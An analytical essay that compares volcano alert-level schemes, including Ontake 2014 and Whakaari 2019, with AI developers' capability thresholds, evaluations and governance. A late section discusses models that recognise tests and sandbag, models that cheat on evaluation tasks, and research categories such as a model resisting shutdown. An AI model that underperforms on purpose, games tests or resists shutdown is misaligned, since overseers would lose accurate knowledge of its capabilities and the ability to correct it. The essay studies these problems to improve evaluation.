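**Fixed numerical triggers.** For a volcano with a record of eruptions, the Japanese agency looks for a trigger that would have been reached before every one of them. Takagi and Yamasato give the example of a volcano that had 60, 70 and 30 earthquakes on the busiest days before three eruptions. The agency would set the trigger at 30 earthquakes a day. If the volcano had also once had 40 earthquakes in a day without erupting, the agency would keep that trigger and accept the false alarm.

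About half of the Japanese volcanoes with alert levels have no observed eruption to base criteria on. For these, the agency may copy the criteria of a similar volcano, as it copied Ontake's for Midagahara and Nikko-Shiranesan. Otherwise it sets the trigger at the most abnormal reading from past unrest. The Philippine observatory has numerical criteria only for Pinatubo and Taal, where scientists have observed many eruptions, and uses verbal criteria for its other four volcanoes.

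Triggers are quick, and outsiders can check whether staff followed them. But triggers only catch eruptions that resemble earlier ones. Between 2000 and 2018, Asama showed its usual sequence of signs five times and erupted each time. On 7 and 25 August 2019, it had small eruptions without those signs while the level was still at 1. Scientists concluded that the volcano's conduit had become partly blocked, and the agency added signs of this to the criteria in 2024. The usual sequence also appeared in 2020 and 2023 without an eruption.

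In their preprint, Takagi and Yamasato also calculated a threat score for each Japanese volcano with alert levels. The score is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, missed eruptions and false alarms, so a perfect score is 1. Asama scored 0.40 and the average was 0.20. On this evidence, the warnings are not reliable even though detailed criteria make the decisions consistent.

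New Zealand's Volcanic Unrest Index uses numbers in a more graded way. Scientists compare ten measurements of earthquakes, ground deformation, heat and gas with set ranges, and combine the results into a score from 0 to 4. A score of 2 or more counts as unrest. The index can help staff describe unrest consistently, but its designers say it is not a tool for forecasting eruptions.

**Expert consensus.** Experts who set a level by consensus can use evidence that no one thought to include in a table, such as an odd change in the type of earthquake, and can discount a reading from a faulty instrument. The American levels depend on this approach because their definitions contain no numbers. However, outsiders can't easily reconstruct the reasoning, and agreement takes time. Users told Fearnley and Beaven that an alert level counts legally as a formal warning, which discourages observatories from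 issuing one until they are more certain.

**Probability methods.** An event tree divides an eruption forecast into smaller questions. Papale's *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* describes a simple tree for Campi Flegrei, a large volcano beside Naples. Scientists estimate the probability of unrest, then the probability that moving magma is causing it, then the probability that the magma will erupt. Multiplying the three gives the probability of an eruption. In an invented example, if unrest is certain, magma is 40 percent likely to be the cause, and such magma has a 25 percent chance of erupting within a week, the probability of an eruption that week is 10 percent.

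In this Bayesian approach, scientists start with estimates from past eruptions or expert judgement and revise them as data arrive. The result depends on which branches they include in the tree. In the Campi Flegrei tree, only the magma branch leads to an eruption, so the tree would not have covered a steam explosion like Ontake's. Papale mentions later versions that cover unrest without magma.

Aspinall and colleagues proposed a different calculation in 2006, using a hidden Markov model. In this model, the volcano is always in one of a few hidden states, such as quiet or close to eruption. Each state has some chance of changing into another over a given time and tends to produce certain readings. Scientists can use a series of several kinds of readings to calculate how likely each state is now, and treat the result as evidence for an alert level. This accounts for the order of events as well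 as the latest reading, but it requires a record long enough to estimate how often the volcano changes state.

All of these methods have to deal with signals that share a cause. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a volcano has a 1 percent chance of erupting in any month. Its earthquakes then increase, which happens 5 times as often in months with an eruption as in months without one. The ground also swells, which happens 4 times as often. The calculation uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

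1. The starting odds are 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.0101.
2. If the signals are independent, the odds become 0.0101 × 5 × 4, or about 0.202. This is a probability of 0.202 ÷ 1.202, or about 17 percent.
3. If the signals share a cause and together multiply the odds only by 6, the odds become about 0.0606. This is a probability of 0.0606 ÷ 1.0606, or about 6 percent.

Independent here means that, among months with an eruption and among months without one, knowing about the earthquakes would not help anyone guess whether the ground was swelling. That is unlikely at a volcano like Asama, where the same rising magma breaks the rock and lifts the ground. Staff who have seen the earthquakes already partly expect the swelling, so it adds little evidence. Both calculations use the same readings, but an official who would close a road at 10 percent would close it based on one and leave it open based on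 the other.

Estimating how closely two signals are connected takes many episodes, and most volcanoes have had few. Experts who discuss the signals one at a time can easily count the same evidence twice. Ontake's criteria mostly avoid double counting because any one sign is enough to raise the level. This also makes them cruder, since 50 earthquakes lead to Level 2 whether or not the ground is also swelling. Evaluators of AI models face a similar problem when several tests measure the same underlying ability.

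### Ontake in 2014

On 10 and 11 September 2014, earthquakes beneath Ontake's summit reached their highest daily counts since the 2007 eruption, according to Yamaoka (2017) in *The Phreatic Eruption of Mt. Ontake Volcano in 2014*. The counts reached the 50 a day that now requires Level 2. The agency detected no tremor or swelling. It did detect low-frequency earthquakes, but far fewer than in 2007, which Yamaoka gives as the main reason it left the level at 1. The earthquakes then became less frequent. The agency published information about the activity, but nobody restricted access to the summit.

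Staff had combined the signals by expert judgement and with some care. One sign was present, two were absent and a fourth was weak. But they were comparing Ontake mainly with a single earlier eruption, which had been very small. The agency now warns that the strength of the signals before an eruption does not necessarily match its size. It also notes that Ontake has tended to erupt when its earthquakes seemed to be dying down, so the quieter days after 11 September should not have reassured staff.

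Saturday 27 September was a fine day in the autumn leaf season, and many climbers were near the summit at lunchtime. About ten minutes before the eruption, instruments recorded tremor and rapid swelling of the mountain, but the warning didn't reach the climbers. According to the Cabinet Office's *Looking Back on the Mount Ontake Eruption*, Ontake erupted at 11:52 a.m. and the agency raised the level from 1 to 3 at 12:36 p.m. The eruption killed 58 people, and five others are missing.

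Large rocks landed up to 1.3 km from the crater, and a flow of ash and gas travelled about 2.5 km. The agency now classes this as a Level 3 eruption. Level 2 would have covered only the area within about 1 km, which would not have protected everyone but would have kept climbers away from the most dangerous ground.

In January 2017, the families of five victims sued, arguing that the agency should have raised the level to 2 and closed the area near the crater (The Japan Times, 2017). The number of plaintiffs later grew to 32. In their appeal to the Tokyo High Court, they argued that the agency's own criteria for Ontake required Level 2 because it had observed an increase in earthquakes and other warning signs.

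In July 2022, the district court found that agency officials had breached their duty of care but not that the breach had caused the deaths and injuries, and it dismissed the claim for damages. On 21 October 2024, the High Court upheld the dismissal and overturned the finding of a breach. By then the plaintiffs had sought a total of ¥376 million, according to The Japan Times (2024).

The two courts disagreed partly over a faint signal in the ground-deformation data. The district court gave it weight as a possible warning sign. The High Court found the change too weak to distinguish from noise, as Jiji Press' *御嶽山噴火、二審も遺族ら敗訴 気象庁の義務違反否定* (2024) reports. Under today's criteria, a similar dispute could decide the alert level, because slight swelling counts if earthquakes increase at the same time.

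According to the Ministry of Justice summary, the High Court held that keeping the level at 1 would have been unlawful only if it was markedly unreasonable, given the volcanology of the time, the purpose of the law and the nature of the officials' work. This gives officials wide discretion, because a decision can turn out to be wrong without being unlawful. An exact published trigger would probably narrow that discretion, since ignoring a clear number is harder to defend than misjudging several signs.

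After the disaster, the agency reviewed its criteria for every volcano with alert levels and published them in stages from 2016. It also renamed Level 1, which was officially called "Normal" at the time of the eruption, although the agency had recorded the most earthquakes in seven years. By August 2017, when Ontake returned to Level 1, the name had become a reminder that the mountain is an active volcano, The Japan Times reported. The new name doesn't help staff choose a level, but it no longer suggests to climbers that Level 1 means safety.

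In February 2022, the agency recorded 97 earthquakes in four hours and raised Ontake to Level 2, according to The Watchers' *Increased seismicity at Mount Ontake, Alert Level raised, Japan* (2022). No eruption followed. The criteria later missed a slower build-up. From about December 2024, Ontake had between a few and about 30 earthquakes a day, always below the trigger. On 21 January 2025, tremor occurred and the ground tilted. The agency thinks this came from the same underground process as in 2014, but again there was no eruption. In May 2025, the agency added the criterion of 100 earthquakes in 10 days to catch such cases.

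When any one sign is enough to put the volcano at Level 2, each new criterion can only make that level easier to reach. The agency has accepted this to reduce the chance of repeating 2014. The criteria do not yet include the evidence that mattered most in 2014, because the agency still counts all volcanic earthquakes together. It is studying whether to count low-frequency ones separately, because they were common before past eruptions and rare afterwards.

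### Who should weigh what

The officials at Ontake had to interpret the earthquakes and, by choosing a level, decide whether people could go near the crater. Volcanologists disagree about whether scientists should do both.

In her 2011 thesis on the five American observatories, *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system*, Fearnley found that broader social and environmental risks play a key role in decisions to change the level, alongside volcanic activity and scientific information. In a 2013 paper, *Assigning a volcano alert level*, she argued that since such factors enter the decision anyway, scientists and officials should discuss them openly and agree on the level together. Observatories in the Philippines and Indonesia already consider social and political factors deliberately.

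Papale accepts her findings but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that volcanic activity has no natural steps, so dividing it into levels is useful only because people attach actions to them. A scientist who raises the level therefore triggers those actions and becomes a decision-maker, even if the scheme includes no instructions. Most countries have not given scientists that authority, and scientists have no special knowledge of what an evacuation would cost. Vague terms such as "elevated" or "increased likelihood" leave them solely responsible.

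If scientists gave probabilities instead of alert levels, as Papale proposes, officials could still define their own levels, for instance by choosing the probability at which each action becomes worthwhile. He makes exceptions for aviation and for volcanoes that threaten few people. Diverting an aircraft or moving a small community is so minor compared with a disaster that even a small probability justifies it, and a simple scale is enough.

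Fearnley and Beaven agree that scientists should not decide non-scientific questions, and they share Papale's worry about the position levels put scientists in, but they don't think probabilities would remove the problem. They argue that research on scientific advice in other fields shows people use information when it is credible, relevant to their decisions and produced in a way they consider fair. Handing over a number isn't enough, because scientists need to know which decisions officials face, and officials need to know how far to trust the estimate. Fearnley and Beaven recommend ongoing discussion, with plans drawn up before a crisis.

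Under Papale's approach, a published probability would have shown how worried the scientists were in September 2014, which the level "Normal" concealed. Officials could also protect a summit at a lower probability than a city. But the number would still depend on judgement, as the difference between 17 and 6 percent shows, and lawyers could argue about how the scientists had combined the signals, just as they argued about Ontake's criteria. Papale's main example is a 2014 exercise at Campi Flegrei, in which one group of scientists simulated the volcano and others calculated its daily probability of eruption. The exercise shows that observatories could do the calculation during a crisis, but not that the results would be accurate. Most observatories also have no expert in statistics.

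By Papale's own reasoning, Ontake may not have needed an elaborate forecast. Closing the ground around a crater for a few weeks is a minor disruption compared with the loss of 63 lives, so a small probability of an eruption would have justified it. The agency lacked an agreement to act on weak evidence when the action would cause little disruption.

The evidence for joint discussion is also limited. Fearnley and Beaven acknowledge that their interviewees, who worked for or with a public-service agency, are likely to favour close contact between scientists and users. The interviews show what participants found useful, but not whether discussion led to better levels. Discussion can also be slow. One official in the Cascades was frustrated that managers debated the wording of a statement during the 2004 unrest when people just needed to know that something had changed. And if a mayor's concern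 about lost tourism can affect the level, the level will mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of danger.

Italy's experience is awkward for both sides. Officials there make the formal decision, as Papale prefers, but he concedes that the scientists who advise them probably still weigh social and economic consequences. Formal separation therefore does not seem to keep the two kinds of judgement apart. Regular discussion between officials and scientists has not removed the difficulty either.

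A more workable division is to weigh the social consequences in advance. In Japan, councils of local officials, agency staff and volcanologists agree on eruption scenarios, hazard maps and evacuation areas before a crisis. Takagi and Yamasato believe this largely solves the communication problem that Fearnley and Beaven describe, though Takagi works for the agency that runs the scheme. The scheme works best where the criteria are exact. Staff who count 50 earthquakes at Ontake can raise the level without thinking about hotel bookings, because the council has already agreed what Level 2 restricts. If they had to decide whether swelling was severe enough for Level 4, they would know from the plan who had to leave, but they would still have to judge the evidence knowing that raising the level would empty a town.

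## Turning model evaluations into a threshold decision

The Japan Meteorological Agency could set Ontake's trigger at 50 earthquakes a day because it had records from three eruptions. AI developers have no comparable record of disasters, so they imagine a disaster and work out what abilities a model would need to cause it. They then test for those abilities, and a few people inside the company decide what the results mean.

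### From a scenario to a written threshold

A developer begins with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI tracks a category of capability only if it meets five conditions. The capability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible path from it to the harm. The possible harm must be severe by the company's definition, must not already be achievable with the tools of 2021, and must be immediate or impossible to undo.

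A serious danger may have no threshold because nobody can yet describe or test it well enough. OpenAI keeps such cases on a separate list of Research Categories, which includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. Nuclear weapons are also on the list, partly because fully studying their development requires access to classified information. This is roughly like USGS declining to rate a volcano Normal when it has no instruments there.

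The developer then puts the threshold into words. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement requires either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or progress equal to a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the faster progress a lagging one, since the company could confirm such progress only after months.

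The High level in the same area is defined less precisely. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. That phrase leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it, as does "clear" swelling in Ontake's criteria for Level 3.

### Proxy tests and alert scores

Developers test whether a model could help novices build a weapon by using proxies, which are safer tasks that call on similar skills, because letting novices build a weapon would be irresponsible. OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every model its framework covers. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have reached the real threshold.

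METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* as a template policy for developers whose models lag behind the leaders. A company that follows it publishes two scores for each test. One is its best estimate of how a model at the threshold would perform. The other is a lower, early warning score, and the company is confident that a model below it has not reached the threshold. The gap between the scores allows for the test being an imperfect proxy for the ability.

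One test in the template, ProtocolQA, consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. METR gives reference scores of 79 percent for human experts, 73.1 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4 percent for its older GPT-4o. METR lets each company set its own alert score but recommends one well below those of both the experts and the reference models, which here means under 57 percent. Any leading model would exceed that, so the alert score is useful only to a company whose models are some way behind.

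Setting the alert score low produces false alarms, as Japan's earthquake triggers do. OpenAI can investigate a flagged model further in what it calls a deep dive. Experts may try to get dangerous help from the model, researchers may run laboratory studies, or an outside organisation may test it.

Under METR's template, evaluators of more capable models look for a task that any model with the dangerous ability could do, then try to show that the model they are testing can't do it. For example, a model that repeatedly fails to correct a simple laboratory procedure probably can't guide a novice through a much harder one. But success at the simple task wouldn't show that the model has the harder ability.

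It also depends on elicitation, since the model may fail only because the evaluators asked badly. The template requires them to try as hard as a malicious person who had obtained the model's weights and code. That can mean retraining the model on harmful tasks, giving it the most useful tools and having several copies work together. OpenAI matches its effort to the access outsiders will have, so it would test a retrained model if it planned to release the weights. In a test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of its model with reduced safety training.

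Better ways to elicit a model's capabilities may appear after testing ends. METR's template has companies repeat the evaluation at least every six months and for any model trained with at least four times the effective computing power of the last one tested. Effective computing power is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.

### Who decides and who can check

At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a model could in principle exceed an indicative score and still fall short of the threshold.

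The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without waiting for the group. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Members may find it hard to deliver unwelcome findings to the person they depend on for reappointment, though they can point to a published procedure when they do.

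Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries out the policy. Anthropic has since rebuilt the policy around Risk Reports, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers further changes to governance and review. Neither OpenAI's framework nor version 2.2 requires an outsider to sign off on the decision. In METR's template, by contrast, an outside organisation joins the company's committee in deciding which abilities the company can rule out.

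Outside evaluators take part on terms the companies set. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and tested its abilities on five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary of its findings, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version.

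METR (2026) had more access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It could use a "railfree" version as well as the final one, and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Evaluators can also examine a company's reasoning. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published its own review. METR promised to revise its review if changes to the public report materially affected its opinion.

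An outsider with this kind of access can test abilities and find weak arguments. Checking a company's own figures on the pace of its research is much harder. METR stated that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and saw conflicts of interest as a problem in setting and evaluating them. A university seismologist can often put her own instrument near a volcano, but METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer grants access.

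### The decisions on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report, with the model on 22 September. The report contains decisions on two chemical and biological thresholds and one for AI research. Anthropic treated the model as having reached one of the three.

Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold that concerns making known chemical or biological weapons. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic gives no test score for this decision but says it released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the same practice for a model Anthropic released in July, in which the new model counted as past a threshold if earlier models did. This shortcut is sensible because it saves Anthropic the effort of proving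 an ability it already guards against, though some users face unnecessary restrictions if Anthropic is wrong.

Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, which concerns making novel weapons. It based this decision on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

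The model's weaknesses are the strongest part of this argument. If someone making a novel weapon would need a skill the model lacks, its high scores elsewhere matter less, which is the logic of METR's template. But this holds only if the person could not supply the skill and the model still fails after a determined attempt to elicit it. An expert using the model as an assistant might well cover some of its gaps.

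The comparison with Mythos 5.1 is less reliable because it carries over any mistake in the earlier decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before, acknowledged some uncertainty about whether Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Anthropic had also cleared July's Opus 5 by comparing it with an earlier Mythos model. A series of such comparisons can gradually raise the baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this by always using the tools of 2021 as its baseline. The Japanese agency takes a similar risk when it copies one volcano's criteria for another, but new AI models, unlike volcanoes, are designed to outperform earlier ones.

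The remaining decision was about AI research. Anthropic put the model's abilities in this area at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, but "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic said external testing was consistent with this conclusion.

In that testing, METR assessed whether Opus 5.5 would "dramatically" accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. These questions are similar but not identical to Anthropic's threshold. METR relied mainly on the model's performance on long, difficult tasks, which is evidence of what the model could do for a researcher rather than of what happened in the company, which Anthropic's internal figures address.

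Measuring a doubling is difficult even with full access. Development also speeds up when a company hires people or buys more computers, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI. The measure also requires a sustained change, so it can confirm a doubling only after the fact. Seven weeks after the September card, in the filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic used a forecast to declare the research threshold met. A regulator who had relied on the card would have had little warning.

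The companies also differ in how much acceleration they consider dangerous. Anthropic's research threshold is a sustained doubling, while the lagging indicator for OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up. If both companies tripled their pace, Anthropic would have passed its threshold and OpenAI would be well short of that indicator.

### How much a clean result proves

Decisions like the one on CB-2 rest partly on a model failing tests, which can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test missed it. As an invented example, suppose evaluators think a new model has a 30 percent chance of having a dangerous ability. Their test flags 70 percent of the models that have the ability and 10 percent of those that don't.

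1. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the ability. The test flags 210 of them and misses 90.
2. The other 700 don't have it. The test wrongly flags 70 and clears 630.
3. The test has therefore cleared 720 models, and 90 of these have the ability. That is 12.5 percent.

A clean result cuts the chance that the model has the ability from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. Whether this is low enough depends on the harm and on how burdensome the safeguards are, but few people would say it rules the ability out. The remaining chance also depends on the starting estimate. If the evaluators had started at 60 percent, which might be reasonable for a model much stronger than its predecessors, the same result would leave a 33 percent chance.

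A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If the two tests have the same error rates and their errors are independent, a second clean result lowers the chance that the model has the dangerous capability from 12.5 percent to about 4.5 percent. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 12.5 percent. Two sets of biology questions in the same format, given to the model with the same prompts, probably share many failures, much as earthquakes and swelling at Asama share a cause.

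The table keeps the 30 percent starting estimate and changes the quality of the test. These figures are also invented.

| Situation | Models with the ability that the test flags | Models without it that the test flags | Chance of the ability after a clean result | Chance after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 70% | 10% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Lower alert score | 90% | 30% | 6% | 56% |
| Weak elicitation | 40% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
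| Test too easy | 99% | 90% | 4% | 32% |
| Models recognise the test and hold back | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |

Lowering the alert score makes a clean result more reassuring and a flag less alarming. This suits a company that follows up its flags with deep dives, because a false alarm then takes up some expert time, while a missed ability may be much worse. Weak elicitation makes capable models look incapable, which nearly doubles the doubt left after a clean result, and the scores alone don't show the problem.

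A test that almost every model passes does little to distinguish dangerous models from the rest. In the table, a flag from such a test raises the estimate only from 30 to 32 percent. A clean result would still be informative, but a leading model will hardly ever produce one.

METR's time horizon, one of the best-known AI measures, is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Measuring it requires tasks long enough that the model fails many of them. In May 2026, METR said that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, where a model gets credit without doing the task as intended.

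Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but evaluators would then have to establish how long skilled people take to complete them, which could mean weeks of paid work for each task. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also described these capabilities as getting harder to measure. A large earthquake can push a nearby seismometer off its scale too, but observatory staff can usually measure the earthquake from a more distant station.

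When models score at or near the maximum on tests, the decision depends more on judgement. The commentator thezvi complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests for Opus 5 were "fully saturated" and that the company was "going on vibes". That complaint would be partly unfair to the later Opus 5.5 decision, for which Anthropic also cited measures of its own pace of development, which have no maximum score. But outsiders can't repeat those measurements, so the evidence that is still informative is the hardest for them to check.

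**Models that recognise a test.** A model may notice signs that it is being evaluated, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar question format, and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. If it deliberately performs badly, evaluators call this sandbagging. In the last row of the table, models with the ability sandbag so well that the test flags them no more often than models without it, so the result gives no information about whether a model has the ability.

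Scientists can misread a volcano, as they did with Asama in 2019, but Asama's conduit would have been blocked whether or not anyone was monitoring it. Testing an AI model, however, may change the result, and this effect may grow as models get better at noticing that they are being tested.

Anthropic's August Risk Report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes, and that models may have stronger covert capabilities. OpenAI includes sandbagging among its Research Categories. It plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or else to assume the highest capability that the model's uncompromised results could plausibly imply. The second option is cautious, but evaluators must first work out which results the model has not compromised.

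Retraining may help, since a model that holds back when prompted may still show an ability after training on the task. Access to the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol, may also help if the model writes that it suspects a test. The absence of such a remark would be weaker evidence, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

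Each company chooses its own tests, so a regulator can't easily tell whether two models are equally close to danger. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay proposing that developers use perplexity, a more general measure, to set shared limits. He also published OpenAI's scores. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the proposal on human control of AI.

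Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that could come next. (In practice it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The evaluator takes the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came, multiplies them together, takes the *N*th root for a passage of *N* words, and divides 1 by the result:

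perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If a model gives the words of a three-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict text better have generally been better at other tasks.

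OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The measure avoids some of the problems described above. It changes gradually, so it doesn't top out the way a pass-or-fail test does, although even a perfect model could not predict every word. The evaluator reads the model's probabilities directly and doesn't have to persuade it to attempt a dangerous task, which leaves less room for weak elicitation and probably less for sandbagging.

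Text-prediction scores are hard to compare across laboratories. The result depends on the passages the evaluator chooses, and a model that saw them in training will score misleadingly well. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their averages per token aren't comparable. Developers could remove some of these differences by agreeing on a secret set of passages and calculating the score per character. They would also have to agree on which version of each model to test, since the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant changes its probabilities.

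Perplexity doesn't reflect gains from longer reasoning either. A model that works on a problem for an hour may solve what it could not solve in a minute, yet its perplexity is the same because the measure covers only the prediction of the next word. OpenAI's 2025 framework states that advances in reasoning can lead to new abilities with less training than before. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still produce a much more dangerous system by letting the model think for longer or giving it better tools.

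OpenAI therefore proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Its two principles are that limits on how far AI may surpass people should change as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitoring because it has found more capable models harder to monitor. It accepts that applying the standards will require some judgement.

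Developers now start from a harm and look for a test that tracks it, while a perplexity limit starts from a measurement and applies to every harm at once. It resembles the limits on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) that some regulators have adopted. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, some experts valued compute limits because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them, while others worried that developers could get around them. The experts widely agreed that compute should not be the only basis for declaring a risk unacceptable, since it is an imperfect proxy. Perplexity probably tracks ability more closely than compute does, but it is also a general measure, so it may be best used to decide which models need tests for specific harms.

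The proposal is also incomplete. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company did not, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Checking would require access to the probabilities that models, including those still in training, assign to each word. For now, companies would have to volunteer these probabilities, as OpenAI did in November.

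## Attaching actions and safeguards to levels

When an observatory raises an alert level, or a developer declares that a model has reached a threshold, the change can trigger an action fixed in advance or only inform the people who decide what to do, depending on how the scheme was designed. Fearnley and Beaven describe a range of practice across countries. At one end, the alert level in effect determines the response, and at the other, the authorities decide without the scientists.

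### Levels that carry an instruction

Japan attaches an instruction to each of its five levels, short enough to fit on a sign at a trailhead.

| Level | Instruction | Whom it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remember that this is an active volcano | Visitors near the crater |
| 2 | Do not approach the crater | Climbers and people who work near the summit |
| 3 | Do not approach the volcano | Everyone on the mountain |
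| 4 | Older people and others who need more time leave; everyone else gets ready | Residents of the danger area |
| 5 | Evacuate | Residents of the danger area |

The instructions are the same at every volcano, but each local council decides in advance which areas they apply to. Mayors then order the closures and evacuations in the plan.

On Montserrat, where the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995, the observatory attaches its access rules to zones, so someone who wants to visit a house needs to know only its zone and that zone's level. According to Fearnley and Beaven, the aim is to get people to move to safe zones or stay out of dangerous ones. A single level for the whole island would either close safe areas or open dangerous ones.

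The main argument for attaching actions to levels is speed. When a volcano goes to Level 3, the mayor doesn't have to call a meeting, because the council has already decided what to do. An instruction also avoids misreadings like the Alaskan pilot's. A climber who knows to stay away from the crater doesn't need to understand what the level implies about the magma.

But under this design, any mistake in the level leads to a mistake in the action. When the Japan Meteorological Agency kept Ontake at Level 1 in September 2014, officials outside the agency had little reason to consider closing the summit, because the plan tied closure to Level 2. False alarms likewise lead to unnecessary restrictions, and Japan's warnings include many errors of both kinds.

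The design also puts pressure on the scientists. If Level 2 closes a ski slope, a staff member who has counted 45 earthquakes may have to decide whether five doubtful signals count too. They know that including the signals could cost the town money and that local businesses would know whom to blame. The agency gave scientific reasons for keeping Ontake at Level 1, but a scheme should not depend on its staff ignoring this pressure.

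### Levels that only inform

The American and New Zealand levels include no advice on what to do, which leaves the choice of action to people who know the place. The emergency managers whom Fearnley and Beaven interviewed had to decide whether to evacuate, where to house evacuees and whether people would heed the warning. Seismologists can't answer those questions from seismic data. The right response to the same level also varies by volcano. A Watch at a remote Alaskan volcano may require little more than changing some flight plans, while a Watch above a town in the Cascades may require arranging buses for an evacuation.

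Das and colleagues describe how New Zealand divides this work among several bodies. GNS Science, the national geological research agency, monitors the volcanoes and sets the alert levels. The National Emergency Management Agency and regional civil defence groups are legally responsible for leading the response. The Department of Conservation manages the risk to visitors on conservation land, which includes the volcanoes of Tongariro National Park.

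GNS Science's *Volcano Key Messaging*, a sheet of standard statements, explains that the level reflects current activity and "is not a forecast of future activity". It adds that eruptions can occur with little or no warning, but it also describes the levels as a guide to "any appropriate response". An emergency manager can reconcile these statements by asking GNS Science what may happen next. They are harder to reconcile for someone booking a boat trip to a crater, whose safety depends on what the volcano does during the trip.

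Advisory levels take some pressure off scientists, but not all of it. In the United States a level still counts as a formal warning, and scientists remember the prosecutions that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. Between 2011 and 2015, five scientists and two emergency managers stood trial over how they had judged and communicated uncertainty. Fearnley and Beaven think the case deepened the divide between scientists and the people who act on their advice.

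The economic pressure mostly moves to whoever decides what action to take at each alert level. This is an improvement if that person is an official who answers to the public, but it may not be if they sell tickets to visit the volcano.

### Whakaari, December 2019

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano off the east coast of New Zealand's North Island. In 2019 it was a popular day trip. Visitors came by boat or helicopter and walked to the edge of the crater lake. The island's private owners had a company, Whakaari Management, that sold licences to tour operators, who decided each day whether to go.

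On 18 November 2019, GNS Science raised the alert level for Whakaari/White Island from 1 to 2, the level for heightened unrest. Tours continued, as they had during earlier periods at level 2. On the afternoon of 9 December, the volcano erupted with 47 people on the island. Most were cruise ship passengers, who had little reason to know what level 2 meant. Das and colleagues report that 22 people died and that several survivors had serious burns.

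The alert level was correct by its own definition, because the volcano was restless and an eruption was possible. GNS Science had said so three weeks earlier. The failure was in how the level was turned into action. In Tongariro National Park, the Department of Conservation would have had to decide what level 2 meant for walkers. At Whakaari, that decision in practice fell to businesses that earned nothing on days they stayed ashore and could lose customers to competitors if they cancelled.

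WorkSafe, the workplace safety regulator, charged 13 organisations and individuals in November 2020. The outcomes were as follows:

- Five tour and flight operators pleaded guilty.
- GNS Science pleaded guilty to a charge about the safety of helicopter crews who flew its staff to the island. The charge did not concern the alert level.
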